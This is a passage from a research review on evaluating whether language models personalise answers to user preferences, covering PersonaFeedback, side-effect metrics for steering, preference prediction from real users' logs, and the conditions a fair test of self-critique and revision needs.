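Separate scores for each preference would also help in testing revision. If a critique names the one preference that a draft missed, the revision should raise the score for that preference without lowering the others. An overall win rate can't show whether this happened.

### PersonaFeedback

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaFeedback*, tested whether models can recognise which of two answers better suits a described user. Their benchmark has 8,298 cases built around 200 personas, which they developed from 20 real profiles with the help of language models. Nine people judged which answer was more helpful and better suited to the persona.

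The easy cases compare a well-suited answer with a generic or mismatched one. The medium and hard cases compare answers of similar quality, and the hard ones are those the annotators agreed on less. The researchers dropped pairs with low agreement, which makes the labels more reliable but removes some cases where the better answer is a matter of taste.

These are the percentages of correct choices on questions written for a particular persona:

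| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 76.5 | 69.1 |
| o3-mini | 91.8 | 77.5 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 85.2 | 75.9 | 70.2 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 54.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 |

ArmoRM, the reward model Ye and Ng used to choose among 32 answers on the general benchmarks, did little better than chance, even with the persona. It may be good at recognising answers that most people like, but these results suggest it would be a poor choice for selecting drafts to suit a particular user. A much larger reward model did about as well as GPT-4.1. The reasoning model o3-mini had almost the same overall score as GPT-4.1, so reasoning gave no clear advantage.

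Choosing between two answers is easier than writing one, so Zhu and colleagues turned 300 of the benchmark's questions into a writing test for Critique-Post-Edit. Several of them had helped create the benchmark, and they used the same method to generate their training questions. The large gains they reported on the test may therefore overstate how well the trained model would handle other kinds of question.

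### Side effects of steering

A revision can satisfy a request and still change things the user wanted to keep. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects by asking models to rewrite news articles, social media posts and other texts. They used formulas to score each text on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, and rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. The four scores place each text at a point in a four-dimensional space.

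Let v₀ be the original text's position, v* the position the user asked for and v the position of the rewrite. The total steering error is the distance ‖v* − v‖. The researchers divide it into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = |error along v* − v₀| / ‖v* − v₀‖

side effects = |error at right angles to v* − v₀| / ‖v − v₀‖

For example, suppose a text scores 0.3 on both difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty raised to 0.7. The rewrite scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3, although the user didn't ask for that. The text moved a straight-line distance of about 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71.

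On 2,048 requests, the best median side-effect score was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models were better at making the requested change but only slightly better at avoiding other changes. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B usually made it more formal too. Its steering error was higher when the user wanted a harder but less formal text (0.535) than when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction (0.404).

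Telling the model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the smallest error helped more. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. But this selection used the same formulas as the test, and no such formula exists for preferences like a gentler tone.

Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B in a simpler setting with only difficulty and formality. Training reduced the average steering error from 0.300 to 0.119, while side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The original model's side effects were low partly because it copied 13% of the texts unchanged, which avoids side effects but ignores the request. When the reward covered only the requested change, side effects rose to 0.366. A model trained this way would score well on a benchmark that checks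 only whether the answer follows the stated preference, because the benchmark doesn't measure side effects.

The researchers didn't test critique and revision, but the same measure would work with the draft as v₀ and the revision as v. It could show, for instance, whether a request for a friendlier opening also made the answer longer.

### Preferences from real people

Models wrote or helped to write most of the preferences in these benchmarks. For *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected daily logs from 42 people over four to six weeks and asked each person 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. They tested how well 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could predict the answers. About half of the logged events were synthetic, added to fill gaps.

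The best model got 55.0% right from the full log, where guessing would give 25%. A description of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers raised the best score to 73.2%. This tests whether models can infer preferences rather than follow them, but it implies that a user who states a preference gives the model information it often can't work out from weeks of behaviour.

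It also suggests that a model may be a poor substitute for the user when judging answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-5.2 received a question, stored memories and two answers, and had to predict which answer the user would prefer. These are its results on pairs with a clear preference:

| Model that wrote the answers | Pairs | Judge's accuracy (%) | Always picking the more common outcome (%) |
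|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 110 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 136 | 58.8 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45 | 61.1 | 75.6 |

For two of the three models, always guessing the same answer would have done better than the judge. Judges do much better on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a recommendation includes jazz. A high agreement rate on PrefEval therefore doesn't show that a judge can predict which of two acceptable answers a person would prefer.

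### What a fair test needs

A test of critique and revision should give the baseline the same preference as the method under test. In a long conversation, the baseline should also include a reminder of the preference, since PrefEval's critique prompt contained one. When the preference is already next to the question, a separate reminder isn't necessary.

Self-critique and the baseline it is compared with should use the same amount of computation. Self-critique makes the model read the conversation three times, so with 100,000 tokens of history it processes about 300,000 input tokens, unless the software can reuse earlier work. With the same amount of computation, the baseline could generate several answers with the reminder and select one. In PrefEval, self-critique did worse than the reminder despite using more computation, so giving both the same amount would probably have widened the gap.

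The judge should be a different model from the critic, preferably from another family. A separate check should cover whether the answers are still factually correct. The person who stated the preference should also rate the answers without knowing which method produced them, since only that person knows whether "concise" meant two sentences or two paragraphs.

The table shows how far the main experiments meet these conditions. "Partly" under compute means the methods produced equal numbers of answers but did not use exactly the same computation.

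| Experiment | Same preference for baseline | Reminder | Equal compute | Independent judge | Facts checked | Rated by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues, conversation | Yes | Not needed | No | Partly | No | No |
| Ye and Ng, five kinds of preference | Yes | Not needed | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, PrefEval | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Okite and colleagues, PERG | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes | Yes | No |
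| Zhu and colleagues, Critique-Post-Edit | Yes | Not needed | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Ueda and Takayanagi, student ratings | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes | Not needed | Yes |

The judge was only partly independent in four cases. In PrefEval, Claude 3 Sonnet judged its own answers along with those of other models, and GPT-4 did the same in some of the Self-Refine tests. Ye and Ng used GPT-4 as the judge, and its preferences had also shaped their reward model. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and their critic had learned from GPT-4o mini, a model from the same company.

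Ueda and Takayanagi's study of personalised stories comes closest to a fair test, because fiction doesn't need fact-checking and the students ranked stories written for their own tastes. But it had only 14 students, and the revised stories took many more model calls than those written in one pass from the same history.

A study that met all six conditions would not need to be very large. Participants could state a preference, ask their own questions and choose between a revised answer and the best of several drafts written with a reminder of the preference, with both options using the same amount of compute. If people chose the revision 60% of the time, about 150 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that they favored it. Repeated choices by the same person aren't fully independent, so 150 participants with one question each would provide better evidence than 15 participants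 with ten each.
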